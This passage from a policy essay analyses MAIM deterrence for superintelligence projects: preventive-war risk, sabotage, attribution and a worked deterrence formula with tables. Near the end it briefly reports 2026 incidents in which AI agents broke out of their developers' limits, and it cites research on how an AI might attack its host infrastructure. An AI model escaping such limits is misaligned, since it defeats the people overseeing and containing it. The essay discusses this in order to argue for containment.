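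Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways AGI might lead to a *preventive war*, one that a state starts to stop the balance of power from turning against it. They judged war unlikely, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

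If they are right, MAIM relies on the less likely kind of attack, one by the state that is behind. The leading state might be more willing to use force to stay ahead than its rival would be to stop it. However, covert sabotage may be likely even if war is not, so their conclusion undermines threats of missile strikes more than threats of cyberattack.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a dilemma for experts. Telling politicians what AI might do could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to a race should make China more aware of the dangers of superintelligence. Under MAIM the dilemma is sharper, because the same fear that would make China's threats credible could also make its leaders attack too soon.

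### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoia because nobody could tell when the critical moment had arrived. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each state to be ready to strike first.

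The milder forms of sabotage might also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that companies could use many AIs to find and fix flaws in their software, until even a powerful state could not break in. The threat would then depend on missiles. If a government also hid its most advanced work, its rival might fire at the wrong data centre.

Wildeford and Delaney fear that a victim might blame the wrong country, since advanced AI could imitate another state's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not require anyone to identify the attacker. That may be true when a state is deciding whether to start a project, but the attacker's identity matters a great deal when an angry government is deciding whom to punish.

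Hendrycks and Khoja's broader reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If a state such as Russia had a weak AI industry and lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, it might prefer open war. They think agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would give frightened governments less drastic options.

These measures would probably help, whether or not states adopted the rest of MAIM. The explicit threat of sabotage is harder to judge, because it could restrain governments that are already considering an attack but could also suggest the idea to governments that are not. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China currently seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. The claim that they would attack each other anyway is therefore weak today, though it would become stronger if one country were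 visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### How reliable the threat would have to be

A simple calculation shows how these doubts add up. Let V be what a government gains if its project succeeds, K what it loses if a rival stops the project, and q the chance that the rival does so. Giving up the project counts as zero. The government goes ahead if

(1 − q) × V > q × K

The threat therefore deters it only if

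q > V ÷ (V + K)

If the prize is worth ten times the loss from being stopped, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if q, the chance that its project is stopped, is above 10/11, or about 91%. To stop the project, a rival must detect it, decide to act and then succeed. If the chances of these steps are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, each given that the previous steps have happened, q is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%. These figures are illustrative.

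| Prize as a multiple of the cost of being stopped | Chance of being stopped that deters the project | Chance required at each step, if all three are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 67% | 87% |
| 10 | 91% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.7% |

A 29% chance of being stopped would deter a government from pursuing superintelligence only if it valued success at less than about 0.4 times what it would lose by being stopped. A government that valued success so little would hardly want superintelligence. One that expects to dominate the world would accept a much higher chance of failure, so threats of sabotage are weakest against the governments that most need to be deterred.

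A state might also lose little by being stopped. Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it. K in the formula would then be little more than the money spent before the project was stopped, and q would have to be close to 100%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government would also have to pay for protection and face increasingly severe attacks if it persisted. This would raise K, but the MIRI essay objects that raising it enough would probably require attacks on targets other than AI, or even a wider war. The essay does acknowledge that governments often dislike large gambles, which the formula leaves out, so a cautious government might give up at a lower value of q.

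The project's own danger could do more to deter it. Let G be the gain from a superintelligence that stays under control, C the harm if it does not, and p the chance of losing control. Then

V = (1 − p) × G − p × C

Suppose G is ten times K, and a catastrophe is five times as bad as success is good.

| Chance that the project loses control | V as a multiple of K | Chance of being stopped that deters the project |
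|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
| 5% | 7 | 88% |
| 10% | 4 | 80% |
| 15% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | −2 | No threat is necessary |

With these numbers, a 29% chance of being stopped changes the government's decision only if the government puts the risk of losing control between about 16% and 17%. It goes ahead despite the threat if its estimate is lower, and would have given up even without the threat if its estimate is higher. Convincing the government that the risk was 20% instead of 10% would do more to deter it than raising the chance of successful sabotage from 29% to 79%.

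The government would act on the risk it perceives, which may differ from the true risk. The calculation also assumes that the government would lose nothing by giving up. If it expected its rival to build superintelligence instead, going ahead would look more attractive, and the threat would have to be even more reliable. Mutual sabotage would reduce this fear a little, because the rival's project would be in danger too.

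### Protecting laboratories or leaving them exposed

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, but security experts are trying to make them more secure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on the judgements of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first, and the top ten also included tamper-resistant hardware to protect model weights. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose, but few governments would dispute that valuable technology needs protection.

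Such protection would weaken MAIM directly. If better security cut the chance that sabotage succeeded from 60% to 30%, the overall chance of being stopped in the earlier example would fall from 29% to about 15%. A threat of severe retaliation would lower that overall chance further by making a rival less willing to act.

Several RAND researchers would welcome this. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised the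 Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think secrecy and heavy protection would cause panic, because rivals would imagine the worst and have no limited way to respond.

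Mazarr's approach is better suited to preventing war than to preventing a loss of control. Once both countries had resilient AI industries, neither would have much reason to attack, though a rival might strike before the protection was complete. But resilience would not slow a reckless project. MAIM might slow one, but it would also carry a greater risk of war. A government's choice between the two approaches should depend partly on how fast it expects AI to improve, since Mazarr's case is much weaker if automated research could produce a sudden lead.

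Security measures that keep foreign hackers out of a laboratory can also help contain its AI systems, a benefit that people debating MAIM tend to neglect. The most cost-effective priorities listed by Gekker and colleagues include research into how an advanced AI might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents broke out of their developers' limits, so leaving laboratories easy to penetrate would be a dangerous way to deter superintelligence.

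States could try to combine the two aims by protecting their software while leaving their buildings open to inspection. A rival could then see roughly how a country was using its chips without being able to steal its models. Large data centres and their power supplies would still be vulnerable to physical attack. But the rival would have few options short of a military strike, the threat that a nuclear-armed state is least likely to believe.
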